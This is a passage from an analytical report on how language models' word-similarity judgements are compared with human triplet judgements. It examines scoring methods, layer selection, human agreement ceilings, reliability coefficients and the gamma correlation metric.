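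The minimal prompt used the same question that people had answered in 3TT, but they chose between two words on a screen and couldn't reply with a sentence. The longer prompt makes the model's task more like theirs in this respect.

Scores were lower with the partial prompt than with the full one, but the models ranked in much the same order. The exception was Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, which did well only with the full prompt. Anyone testing it with only the partial prompt would have concluded that it was bad at judging similarity.

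A better program for reading the replies might have recovered a choice from many of the invalid ones. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) classified models' replies to multiple-choice survey questions. Simple string matching got 55% of them right, while a language model trained on 1,000 hand-labelled replies got 99%. For triplets, even accepting any reply that contains only one of the targets would help, though this would still miss replies that contain more than one, such as "Meow is closer to cat than rat is".

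### Scoring by answer probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A researcher can end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the two targets without letting the model write anything. If "rat" has a probability of 0.02 and "meow" 0.06, the choice is "meow". The probabilities become 0.25 and 0.75 when rescaled to add up to 1. This method works for pretrained models, never produces an invalid answer, and measures how strongly the model favours one target.

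But a word's probability depends on more than how well it answers the question. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) lists word frequency, length and the way the model splits words into tokens as other influences. The probability of a word split into several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so a long, rare word such as "pumpernickel" tends to get a lower probability than "pantry", even when both answer the question equally well.

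One solution is to label the options with letters and compare the letters' probabilities. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) does this for exam questions with four options. It takes the model's raw scores for the letters A to D as the first token of the reply and converts them to probabilities that add up to 1. Each question is asked four times, with each option appearing once in every position, and each option's probabilities are averaged. A triplet question with two targets needs only two orders, because each target has only two possible positions.

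A model's most probable first letter is not always the answer it goes on to write. Wang and colleagues compared the two for six instruction-tuned models. On a general knowledge test, they differed for 51.4% of questions with Meta's smallest Llama 2 chat model, but only 9.0% with Mistral's Mixtral. Some replies began with a word like "Sure", and others were refusals. Scoring by first tokens can greatly lower a model's score. In *Look at the Text* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 50.8% on the same test by its written answers and 30.2% by its first tokens.

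Kauf and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about probabilities, but they compared whole sentences, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Three models of 7 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability 71% to 82% of the time. When asked about plausibility directly, two of the three models did no better than chance, before or after tuning. The tuned version of the third, Mistral, did better when asked to choose between the sentences (84%) than when scored by probability (73%).

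The two sets of results are compatible. A model's probabilities are informative for ordinary sentences because it was trained to predict such sentences, but the first token of a reply is only a stand-in for the answer. A triplet has no obvious pair of ordinary sentences to compare, and any sentence linking "cat" with "rat" and "meow" would favour one kind of link over another. Answer probabilities would therefore be a useful addition to the tests of Linhardt and colleagues, but for instruction-tuned models they would need checking against the written answers.

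### An early test with GPT-3.5

The order of the words mattered even more in an earlier odd-one-out experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In *Characterizing Human and Zero-Shot GPT-3.5 Object-Similarity Judgments*, McKnight and Fyshe (2024) asked whether a model's answers could replace some of the human answers in a large collection. They took 1.46 million THINGS triplets that people had judged from photographs, gave GPT-3.5 the names of the objects, and told it to say which one did not match.

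GPT-3.5 strongly preferred certain positions in the list, whereas people chose the three positions about equally often. The researchers therefore put the words in all six possible orders and took the most frequent answer. Their reported total of 4,385,040 responses is enough for only three orders per triplet (own calculation), so either the total or the description of the procedure seems to be wrong.

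They fitted a vector to each object so that the vectors predicted the odd-one-out answers, separately for human answers, GPT-3.5 answers and mixtures of the two. They then correlated the similarities between objects in each set of vectors with those in vectors from a separate set of human answers. The score is this correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, rather than a count of matching answers.

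| Share of human answers kept | Human answers only | Gaps filled with GPT-3.5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.933 | no gaps |
| 87.5% | 0.933 | 0.926 |
| 75% | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| 50% | 0.924 | 0.750 |
| 12.5% | 0.853 | 0.507 |
| 0% | no answers | 0.437 |

An eighth of the human answers worked much better alone than with GPT-3.5's answers added. McKnight and Fyshe conclude that adding GPT-3.5's answers made the result worse at every proportion they tested. This holds for their main measure, which uses dot products. On a second measure, which uses cosine similarity, the mixtures did slightly better than human answers alone when 75% of the human answers were used (0.774 against 0.763), and equally well at 87.5%. Large amounts of GPT-3.5 data clearly hurt the result on both measures, but small amounts clearly hurt it only on the dot-product measure.

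Some of the gap must come from giving the model words while showing people photographs. Colour was among the features that GPT-3.5's answers captured worst, and the word "banana" doesn't show a colour. The experiment also tested an old model, chosen partly because the small open models of the time could not answer such questions coherently.

### Choosing the best layer

Using vectors also requires choosing where in the model to read them. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks and therefore 96 places to take a vector from (own calculation), each with its own choice accuracy. Linhardt and colleagues report the highest accuracy for each model. Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, also use each model's best layer, reasoning that different layers represent different levels of abstraction.

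Accuracy changes from layer to layer differently in each model, which is a good reason not to use one fixed layer for all of them. In OpenELM-1.1B, a small Apple model, accuracy rises almost steadily until the last third of the network. In Gemma2-2B, it has two peaks. A rule such as "use the middle layer" would score one model near its best and another in a dip. Instruction tuning also changes the pattern, making the two peaks in the Gemma 2 models much flatter.

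Across the models, accuracy tends to keep rising until the later layers. This is surprising for single words, since there is no surrounding text to process. According to the *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), Liu and colleagues (2024) found that word meaning peaked earlier in Llama 2, around layers 6 to 8 of 32. They used a task about the meaning of words in context, so the best layer probably depends on the task as well as the model.

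Linhardt and colleagues report the maximum score across layers, but they picked the layer on the same 2,539 triplets that they used for the score. Some layers do well on these triplets partly by luck, and picking the highest score favours those layers. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), a study that matches vectors for images with vectors for text, notes that searching all pairs of layers inflates the scores in this way.

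The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n triplets is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.82 and n = 2,539 it is about 0.008, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.805 to 0.835 (own calculation). If all 96 places in Llama 3.1 8B were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would overstate the true accuracy by about 0.02 on average (own calculation). The actual overestimate is probably much smaller, because neighbouring layers have similar vectors and make mostly the same mistakes.

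It is likely to be largest for attention layers. Linhardt and colleagues measured how much accuracy varies across layers by summing the absolute changes from one layer to the next. Attention layers vary most and the residual stream least, which makes sense because each block adds only a little to the residual stream. The residual stream also often gives a model's best score. When it doesn't, the best score usually comes from a single attention layer, and a single high score among scores that vary this much can be due to chance.

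Even without this problem, a difference of 0.01 between two models, or 25 triplets, means little. Both models answer the same triplets, so the standard error of the difference depends on how often they choose differently. It is 0.006 if they differ on 10% of triplets and 0.009 if they differ on 20% (own calculation). These figures treat the triplets as independent, but many share words, so the true errors may be somewhat larger. The ranking of the models near 0.80 is therefore mostly noise, but gaps of 0.1 or more are far too large to be explained by sampling error or layer selection.

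Selection also favours the vectors over written answers. The representational score is the best of dozens, while the behavioural score comes from one prompt chosen in advance to reduce invalid answers. This difference alone could give the vectors a lead of 0.01 or 0.02.

The remedy is to choose the layer using some of the triplets and score it on the rest. For example, a researcher could split the triplets into five equal groups, pick the best layer on four of them, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been used for scoring. Every triplet would then count towards the score, but none would help choose the layer it is used to test.

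## How far do people agree, and what ceiling does that set?

Choice accuracy counts every majority choice equally, even though nearly everyone chose that answer on some triplets and barely half did on others. The votes used to determine the correct answer also show how many people chose it.

### The agreement index and the majority share

Suppose n₁ people choose the first target and n₂ choose the second. The majority choice is the target with more votes. The majority share m is the fraction of people who chose it, and the agreement index a is the difference between the two counts divided by all votes:

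m = max(n₁, n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

a = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂)

For "abacus", 22 people chose "calculator" and 2 chose "chopstick", so m = 22/24 = 0.92 and a = 20/24 = 0.83. The winning target has half of all votes plus half of the difference, which gives a simple relation between the two measures:

m = (1 + a) / 2

The table applies both to votes that Borghesani and colleagues published. The last column is the chance that two different voters picked at random gave the same answer (own calculation).

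| Anchor | Targets | Votes | a | m | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abacus | calculator / chopstick | 22–2 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 84% |
| trolley | carousel / grocery | 22–7 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 62% |
| coffeemaker | kitchenette / thermos | 13–12 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 48% |
| chandelier | ballroom / candlestick | 13–13 | 0 | 0.50 | 48% |

The index averages 64.28% over 2,457 triplets. The relation between a and m also holds for averages, so the mean majority share is (1 + 0.6428)/2 = 0.82. On average, then, 82% of people chose the majority answer, not 64%. Linhardt and colleagues list this 0.82 as the human score, which they define as the fraction of human choices that match the majority. Their set of triplets differs slightly, but not enough to change the rounded figure.

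Two people agree with each other less often than one person agrees with the majority. Two random raters of the same 3TT triplet should agree about 73% of the time, a figure calculated for this report from the index's mean and standard deviation (26.47 points).

### Two ceilings

A model can be scored against individual answers or against the majority choice, and the best possible score depends on which.

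If models are scored against individual answers, one that picks "calculator" matches 22 of the 24 people. No model can match more, because it gives only one answer and people gave two different ones. The best possible score over the whole set is therefore the mean majority share, 0.82. If models are scored against the majority choice instead, one that always picks it scores 1.0. The average rater scores 0.82 by this method, so a model can score higher than the average rater.

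The two cases are easy to confuse because the number is the same in both. Readers used to the THINGS studies may also confuse them because those studies compare models with individual people's answers, and there the human agreement figure is a limit.

A model's score can differ greatly depending on whether researchers compare it with individual answers or with the majority answer. In *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters* (2026), 688 people answered questions by choosing between two made-up words, and the researchers compared their choices with a language model's. The model agreed with 65.7% of the individual answers, but with the majority on 378 of the 440 items, or 86%.

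The two scores are linked. Each triplet on which a model misses the majority choice lowers its score against individuals by that triplet's agreement index:

score against individuals = mean majority share − (sum of a over the missed triplets) / (number of triplets)

Choosing "thermos" instead of "coffeemaker" barely lowers agreement with people, while choosing "chopstick" instead of "abacus" lowers it twenty times as much. Scoring against the majority answer counts each as one error.

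Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, argue that when there is no definite right answer, researchers should score against one rater at a time and average the results. *Pseudowords as probes* does this, comparing the model's answer on each item with every participant's. The argument is persuasive for 3TT, since it makes little sense to penalise a model heavily for choosing the less popular answer when people split 13–12. The majority score is still useful for comparing models, and it is easier to interpret because its maximum doesn't depend on how much people disagree. Both scores come from the same votes, so reporting both would require no extra data.

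### What "human-level" means

Linhardt and colleagues conclude that even small models can reach "human-level alignment", by which they mean that a model picks the majority choice about as often as a randomly chosen rater does. This is a modest standard, because individual raters have their own associations and lapses of attention. The majority vote of three random raters would match the full majority on about 88% of triplets (own calculation).

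Resnick and colleagues turn this idea into a measure called rater equivalence, the smallest number of human raters whose combined judgement performs as well as the model. A model that scores 0.82 on 3TT is equivalent to about one rater by this kind of count, if three raters combine their answers by simple majority and the full majority is the standard.

A model with a majority score of 0.82 may score slightly lower than one rater against individual answers, depending on where its errors fall. People mostly differ from the majority on triplets that divide people in general, but a model can also fail on triplets that people find easy, as all 17 pretrained models did with "cat", "rat" and "meow". The table shows what this model would score against individuals in two cases (own calculation).

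| Who answers | Against the majority | Against individuals |
|---|---|---|
| A random rater | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| A model whose errors are spread evenly over all triplets | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| A model that errs only on triplets with a = 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| A model that always picks the majority choice | 1.00 | 0.82 |

All three models have the same majority score, but the second does a little worse than a person and the third does clearly better. Linhardt and colleagues report only the majority score, so we can't tell from their result which case applies.

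The human standard also depends on how careful the raters are. If one answer in ten in 3TT were a random click, the careful answers alone would have a majority share of about 0.86 (own calculation), and a model at 0.82 would score below the average careful rater. Hebart and colleagues excluded almost 15% of the answers in the full THINGS collection because they came from workers who were too fast, too repetitive or inconsistent about their age. Researchers can use the 3TT data to remove careless raters, which would probably raise its human score too.

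### When a vote helps set its own standard

A small flaw in the human score of 0.82 is that each rater's vote helps form the majority it is compared with. If 25 raters had no opinion and voted by flipping coins, one side would still win, usually by a few votes, and the majority share would average 0.58 instead of 0.50 (own calculation). The agreement index would then average 0.16, even though the raters don't really agree.

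Leave-one-out scoring removes this effect. It takes one rater away, finds the majority choice of the others, checks whether the absent rater agrees with it, and repeats this for every vote:

leave-one-out score = (number of votes that match the majority of the other raters) / (number of votes)

A tie among the others counts as half a match. For the 25 coin-flippers, the score is exactly 0.50 on average.

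The correction matters far less for 3TT, because one vote rarely decides the result. In a 13–12 split, removing one of the 13 leaves a tie, so the average rater's score falls from 0.52 to 0.26. When the lead is two or more votes, removing one rater never changes the winner. Only 16 of the 2,555 triplets ended in a tie, which suggests that about 30 more were decided by a single vote. Leave-one-out scoring would then lower the human score by only about 0.003 (own calculation).

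This also gives a good estimate of the ceiling against individual answers. The ordinary majority share tends to overstate what a model could achieve on new raters, because chance inflates the leading answer's share. The leave-one-out score tends to understate it, because the other raters' majority answer sometimes differs from what most people would choose. For 3TT the two are so close that the ceiling is 0.82 either way.

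### How stable is the majority choice?

A different group of 25 people might choose different targets. To test this, Borghesani and colleagues drew two random groups of 200 raters and computed how often the groups agreed, repeating the process 1,000 times. Average agreement was 83.63%.

This figure understates how stable the full majority is. The 200 raters are 15% of the 1,322 who took part, so each group supplies about four votes per triplet instead of 25 (own calculation). Small groups disagree more often because one or two unusual votes can change the result.

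The published spread is also strangely wide. Agreement between the groups ranged from 65.28% to 94.31%, with a standard deviation of 3.88 points. Chance would produce a standard deviation below one point if each comparison used all 2,457 triplets, but one of 3.88 points if each used about 90 (own calculation). Perhaps the code skipped triplets on which either group had too few votes. The remaining triplets would then have somewhat more than four votes per group, but far fewer than 25.

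The number of ties gives a better estimate for the full panel. Few triplets are close to an even split, so a second panel of 25 people would probably pick the same target on about 95% of triplets (own calculation). A model that always made the choice most people in the population would make should therefore score about 0.97 on 3TT, because the 25 voters happened to lean the other way on a few triplets. This is in practice the noise ceiling for choice accuracy, and the best models in *Cat, Rat, Meow* are about 15 points below it.

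Borghesani and colleagues used the 83.63% as their human standard when they concluded that the sensorimotor norms, at 74.54%, fall short of agreement between people. However, they compared the norms with the full majority, and the groups with each other's much noisier majorities. This favours the norms, so the conclusion holds. But if a model scored 85% against the full majority, it would be wrong to say that it had exceeded human agreement.

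They also compared four age groups, from under 30 to over 50, and found that every pair agreed about as well as the random groups did. That rules out a large effect of age. A small effect could go unnoticed, because the age groups had 251 to 501 members and their larger size alone should have made them agree slightly more than the random groups of 200.

### Correcting for chance

Two people who guess agree half the time on an anchored question, so 73% agreement is less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa, a coefficient for two raters, compares their observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that they would reach by chance if each kept their overall preference for one option or the other:

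κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If the order of the two targets is random, pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 2pₒ − 1. For pₒ = 0.73, kappa is 0.46, a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Kappa needs two raters who have judged many of the same items. In 3TT each person judged about 50 triplets out of 2,555, so two raters have only about one triplet in common (own calculation). Krippendorff's alpha solves this problem by pooling all pairs of answers to the same item, whoever gave them. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, define it as

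α = 1 − (observed disagreement within items) / (disagreement expected from the overall mix of answers)

In 3TT the observed disagreement is about 0.27 and the expected disagreement is 0.5, so alpha is also 0.46 (own calculation).

For questions with two equally common answers, neither coefficient adds information to the raw agreement, since both only rescale it so that guessing scores 0. They add much more when one answer is rare. Nakamura and colleagues had three people label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using one yes-or-no question per study. In a study about commercial issues, the labellers agreed on 90% of the labels, but alpha was only 0.37, because few texts were about such issues and people who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree by chance. In a study about gun control, they agreed on 72% of the labels, yet alpha was slightly higher, at 0.41.

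The same problem could arise in 3TT by accident. In most triplets, the majority of raters chose the target listed first in the file, so coding the answers as "first" and "second" in that order would give an alpha of about 0.42 instead of 0.46 (own calculation). The raters saw the targets in random order, so researchers should code the answers in random order too.

### Split-half reliability

Another way to measure how far human data can be trusted is to divide the raters in two and compare the halves. For triplets, it works as follows:

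1. Randomly divide the people who judged each triplet into two equal groups.
2. In each group, compute the fraction who chose a particular target.
3. Correlate the two sets of fractions across all triplets.
4. Repeat with many random divisions and average the correlations.

The result, r, is too low for the full panel, because each half has only half of the votes. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the correlation that two full panels would reach:

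ρ = 2r / (1 + r)

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which measures how unrelated text changes models' answers, shows the size of the correction. On one benchmark, the lowest split-half correlation was 0.60, which the formula raises to 0.75. A general version for k raters starts from the reliability of a single rater, r₁:

ρ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

With two balanced options, r₁ is the same as alpha. For 3TT, r₁ = 0.46 and k = 25.5 give ρ = 0.96 (own calculation), so single raters are quite unreliable but the average of 25 is very reliable. The agreement index is noisier than that average because it measures only the size of the lead, not which target won, and this noise limits how high gamma can be.

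The term "noise ceiling" has two meanings here as well. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked roughly 30 people per word which kinds of properties they associate with it. It split them in half 1,000 times and applied the correction, which gave a human ceiling of 0.924 for abstract words. This is how well a second panel of the same size would match the first. A model can score higher because it need not have the noise that a second panel would.

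The limit for such a model follows from a formula that *The Illusion of Robustness* also gives. If two measurements have reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂, noise lowers the correlation between them to

observed correlation = true correlation × √(ρ₁ρ₂)

A model without noise has a reliability of 1, so its highest expected correlation with human ratings is √ρ, where ρ is the reliability of those ratings. *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares word properties predicted by a model with the average ratings of eight people, uses √ρ as its ceiling and divides the model's correlation by it. For the abstract words in *The Grounding Gap*, this ceiling would be √0.924 = 0.96 (own calculation). A model with a correlation of 0.94 would be above the ceiling if it is set at ρ (0.924) but below it if it is set at √ρ (0.96), so "reached the noise ceiling" is ambiguous unless the ceiling is specified.

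### The ceiling of the THINGS judgements

The best-known noise ceiling for triplets comes from odd-one-out judgements of THINGS photographs. Zheng and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 random triplets and kept the 614 that still had at least 20 answers after they removed careless participants. They took the average share of the most common answer, 67.3%, as the highest accuracy any model could reach. Their model reached 63.7%, which is 89% of the way from guessing to that ceiling (this report's calculation).

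Later figures are similar. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite 67.22%, with a margin of 1.04 points. Hebart and colleagues give 68.91% for the original set of repeated triplets, and 68.74% and 67.67% for two new sets. The small differences for the original set may come from different rules for excluding answers.

All of these are majority shares, so a model scored against individual answers can't beat them. They also include each rater's own vote, which raises them. With three options, 25 people guessing at random would show an average majority share of about 0.43 instead of 0.33 (own calculation). The increase in the published ceilings must be much smaller, but it is probably larger than in 3TT, because people are close to guessing on many random triplets.

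Rescaling the ceilings so that guessing is 0 and unanimity is 1 gives about 0.51 for THINGS and 0.64 for 3TT (own calculation). People therefore seem to agree more on 3TT, even though Borghesani and colleagues chose many triplets on which the word-vector models disagreed. The rescaling doesn't remove other differences between the tasks. For example, THINGS uses photographs while 3TT uses words, and the questions take different forms.

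Hebart and colleagues also measured how consistent individuals are by showing some participants the same triplet twice, with at least 16 others in between. The two answers matched 86.34% of the time. The researchers treat this as an upper bound because some participants must have remembered their first answer. It is still far above 68%, which suggests that much of the disagreement between people comes from stable differences in how they see the objects rather than from carelessness. A model given each person's identity could use those differences to exceed the ordinary ceiling, which applies only to models that give everyone the same answer.

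### The 75% agreement on tools and reptiles

*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* reports another figure for agreement among people, an average of 75% on anchored triplets. Eighteen people each judged 200 random triplets made from 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. The researchers used 90% of the answers to place the 30 words in a three-dimensional space, and distances in that space also predicted 75% of the remaining answers.

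It isn't clear how they measured that agreement. According to the same paper, reliability could not easily be computed for the triplets because each participant judged a unique set. With 12,180 possible triplets, two participants who each drew 200 at random would share only about three (own calculation), so any estimate from shared triplets would rest on few comparisons.

The 75% is close to the 73% for two random raters in 3TT, but the triplets are very different. In 52% of the possible triplets, one target belongs to the same category as the anchor and the other doesn't, as when the anchor is a snake and the targets are a lizard and a hammer. If people agreed perfectly on those and chose at random on all the others, they would agree 76% of the time (own calculation). The real pattern is surely less extreme, but 75% agreement could still come mostly from people telling categories such as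 reptiles and tools apart, so it shouldn't serve as a general standard for anchored triplets.

### Comparing models and people on equal terms

Several 2026 studies report agreement between models and people alongside agreement among people. These comparisons are fair only if both are measured against the same standard. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows that using different standards can easily reverse the result.

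One study examined language models that grade written answers in Indian languages, with three human raters for each answer. On the most objective criterion, whether the answer did what the task required, the scores of two human raters had a correlation of 0.474, and those of a model and a single human rater had a correlation of 0.418. Comparing the models with the average of all three raters instead raised the correlation to 0.519, which would put the models above people.

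The rise comes from averaging alone. The average of three raters is less noisy than a single rater, and reliability formulas predict that the correlation will grow by a factor of √(3 / (1 + 2 × 0.474)) = 1.24. Multiplying 0.418 by this factor gives 0.519, the reported value (own calculation).

To make the comparison fair, Mukherjee and colleagues set aside one rater and compared both that rater and the model with the average of the other two. On the objective criterion, the models agreed with that average slightly less than people did. On two more subjective criteria, the agreement between a model and a person was 58% of the agreement between two people for the quality of the language, and 66% for the presence of made-up content. The models agreed with each other about as much as people did, so agreement among models isn't evidence that they agree with people.

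By this standard, the human score in *Cat, Rat, Meow* is nearly fair. The average rater and the model are both scored against the same majority of about 25 votes, and the rater has only a tiny advantage because their own vote counts toward it. It would be unfair to compare the models' 0.82 with the 73% for two random raters.

In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) compared how people and six models completed 846 word analogies, averaging the word vectors of the answers to each one. Two random halves of the human answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.898, while the similarity between people and a model ranged from 0.781 to 0.825. Each analogy had about 31 human answers, so each half had only 15 or 16, and the noise in such small groups lowers the similarity between them. The gap between people and models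 is therefore probably larger than it looks. People rated the completions of five of the six models higher than human ones on average, so the gap doesn't mean that the models did worse.

Nakamura and colleagues found much closer agreement. They compared 13 models with the three human labellers, using alpha for every pair of groups. In the seven studies where people agreed more, alpha among people averaged 0.61, and all models except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with people. In the other seven, alpha among people averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. A model can agree with people more than people agree with each other when it is more consistent than any one person.

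The human standard in that study was low partly because the labellers had no training and didn't discuss difficult cases. For one study, whose human alpha was about 0.27, the researchers wrote clearer instructions with explicit rules for mixed cases. The same three people then reached 0.64, and several models came close to that. A ceiling therefore depends on the question as well as on the people who answer it. 3TT doesn't specify what "closer in meaning" covers. Raters would probably agree on more than 82% of their choices if they knew whether to look for things of the same kind or things that go together.

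## How is gamma computed, and what does it measure?

Gamma (γ) accounts for how much people agree, which choice accuracy does not. It is high when a model has a clear preference on triplets where people agree and only a slight one where they are split.

### The formula

Linhardt and colleagues define the score as

γ = ρ(a, 1 − c)

The first list, a, holds the agreement index of every triplet, from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. The distance ratio c comes from the model. It is the smaller of the two cosine distances between anchor and targets, divided by the larger. If both targets are equally far from the anchor, c is 1 and the model has no preference, while a c near 0 means that one target is much closer. Subtracting c from 1 gives a margin that grows with the strength of the preference:

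1 − c = (larger distance − smaller distance) / larger distance

The symbol ρ stands here for the Pearson correlation, although other authors often use it for Spearman's. With x̄ and ȳ as the averages of the two lists,

ρ(x, y) = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

A triplet raises the numerator if its agreement and margin are both above average or both below, and lowers it if one is above and the other below. The denominator rescales the result to between −1 and 1. A γ of 1 means the triplets lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted by agreement and margin, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

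Each layer of a model has its own vectors and therefore its own γ. Linhardt and colleagues excluded the 16 ties from γ, as they did from choice accuracy, although γ doesn't need a winner. Including them would be useful, because a strong preference is least justified on a tie. The ties make up 0.6% of the judged triplets but account for almost 4% of the variance in agreement (own calculation).

### A worked example

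Take four invented triplets with 25 votes each.

| Votes | a | Distances to the anchor | c | 1 − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–1 | 0.92 | 0.30 and 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 20–5 | 0.60 | 0.50 and 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 13–12 | 0.04 | 0.60 and 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 22–3 | 0.76 | 0.70 and 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The average agreement is 0.58 and the average margin 0.306. Multiplying each triplet's two deviations from these averages and adding up the products gives 0.201. The squared deviations add up to 0.440 for agreement and 0.227 for the margin, so

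γ = 0.201 / √(0.440 × 0.227) ≈ 0.64

In the first three triplets, the model's margin shrinks as agreement among people falls, and these three alone would give a γ of 0.99. The last triplet lowers γ because 22 of 25 people agreed, but the model's margin was close to zero.

### Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, and Spearman's correlation

Psychologists use a different gamma, named after the statisticians Leo Goodman and William Kruskal. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe it as a very common measure of how well people's confidence tracks whether their answers are right. Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, call this ability "resolution". The γ of Linhardt and colleagues instead compares a model's margin with agreement among other people, and does not measure whether the model is right.

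Goodman and Kruskal's gamma is also computed differently. It subtracts the number of pairs of cases that the two lists put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then divides by the total of both, ignoring ties. In the worked example, four pairs have the same order, one has the opposite order and one is tied, so this gamma is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.60.

Linhardt and colleagues also computed their own score with Spearman's correlation, which applies Pearson's formula to the ranks of the values instead of the values themselves. The agreement ranks in the example are 4, 2, 1 and 3, and the margin ranks are 4, 3, 1.5 and 1.5, because tied values share the average of their ranks. Spearman's correlation for the example is 0.63.

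The two versions can differ much more on real data. Spearman's correlation is 1 whenever a higher margin always goes with higher agreement, even if the relation is curved. But it ignores the size of the differences, so the step from 24–1 to 25–0 can count as much as a much larger one. Many of the human ranks are also tied, since 25 votes can produce only 13 different values of a. Linhardt and colleagues found the same broad pattern with both versions, in which γ rises with choice accuracy from layer to layer.

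### The missing choice

That pattern doesn't follow from the definition, because neither a nor c records which target anyone chose. The agreement index uses the absolute vote difference, and the distance ratio always divides the smaller distance by the larger.

If the model in the example chose the majority target on all four triplets, swapping its two distances on the 24–1 triplet would make it choose the target that only one person in 25 picked. Choice accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%, but c would stay at 0.33 and γ at 0.64. Swapping the distances on every triplet would lower accuracy to 0% and still leave γ at 0.64. The reversed comparison that probably spoiled the published scores of the older embeddings would therefore not have affected their γ.

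This matters most where people agree strongly and the model disagrees with them. On "cat", "rat" and "meow", a pretrained model that put "rat" much closer to "cat" than "meow" would usually get a higher γ than one that only just preferred "rat", even though the second model is nearer to the human answer. A model with a choice accuracy of 0.82 gets about 457 of the 2,539 triplets wrong (own calculation), and on all of them a margin that grows with human agreement raises γ when it should lower it.

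### A signed alternative

The remedy is to keep the signs. Let s be the signed vote difference and d the signed similarity difference:

s = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

d = cos(anchor, target 1) − cos(anchor, target 2)

Both are positive when the first target is ahead and negative when the second is. *LAMB* (2026), which tests a language model for Latin, already uses a signed margin of this kind. It subtracts the anchor's similarity to the wrong item from its similarity to the right one and averages the result over all triplets, so a mistake by a wide margin lowers the average more than a mistake by a narrow one. That test has a fixed right answer for each triplet, whereas correlating d with s would also reflect how many people chose each target.

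The order of the targets needs some care. In 3TT the majority chose the first-listed target in 70% of triplets, so an ordinary correlation would partly depend on how the file happens to be arranged. Entering each triplet twice, once in each order, solves this. Both averages are then zero and the Pearson formula simplifies to

signed score = Σ s d / √(Σ s² × Σ d²)

The next table applies it to the four invented triplets.

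| Change to the model | Choice accuracy | γ | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Choice reversed on the 13–12 triplet | 75% | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Choice reversed on the 24–1 triplet | 75% | 0.64 | −0.35 |
| All four choices reversed | 0% | 0.64 | −0.87 |

The signed score hardly changes when the model picks the word chosen by 12 people over the one chosen by 13, but it drops sharply when the model picks the word chosen by one person over the one chosen by 24. The other two scores don't distinguish between these cases.

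The signed score would be a poor replacement for γ, though, because it mostly rewards correct choices. A model that always picked the majority target by the same margin would provide no information about where people disagree, but with the averages in 3TT it would get a signed score of about 0.92 (own calculation). If it picked the majority target 82% of the time, with its errors spread evenly, it would still get about 0.59. To see what the margins add, a researcher could compare a model's signed score with the score it would get if all its margins were equal. Another way to account for the model's choice, which γ leaves out, would be to report γ separately for the triplets the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

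### Ratios or differences?

Linhardt and colleagues measure the model's preference by a ratio of distances, while the signed score above uses a difference in similarity. The two measures can give different results. Distances of 0.01 and 0.02 have the same ratio as distances of 0.50 and 1.00, but their difference is fifty times smaller.

Which is better depends on how distances turn into votes. Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, tried both kinds of rule on anchored questions about pictures, such as floor tiles and neckties. They used the answers to place each object at a point in space. In their ratio rule, the probability of choosing a target is the squared distance to the other target divided by the sum of both squared distances. For vectors of equal length, squared distance is proportional to cosine distance, so the rule can be written in terms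 of c (own calculation):

share choosing the closer target = 1 / (1 + c)

expected agreement = (1 − c) / (1 + c)

If c is 0.5, two thirds of people choose the closer target and the expected agreement is 0.33, but the margin used in γ is 0.5. The relation between margin and agreement is curved, so a model that predicted people perfectly by this rule would fall slightly short of γ = 1. With margins spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation would be 0.98 (own calculation). Under this rule, the relation would be exactly linear if the difference in distance were divided by the sum of the two distances instead of by the larger one.

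Tamuz and colleagues justify the ratio by noting that many perceptual systems respond to relative rather than absolute differences. Their final version adds a small constant μ to each distance, which weakens preferences between targets that are both very close to the anchor. With μ = 0.1 on the cosine scale, this version predicts that 52% of people choose the closer target when the distances are 0.01 and 0.02, and 65% when they are 0.50 and 1.00 (own calculation). The distance ratio c is the same in both cases.

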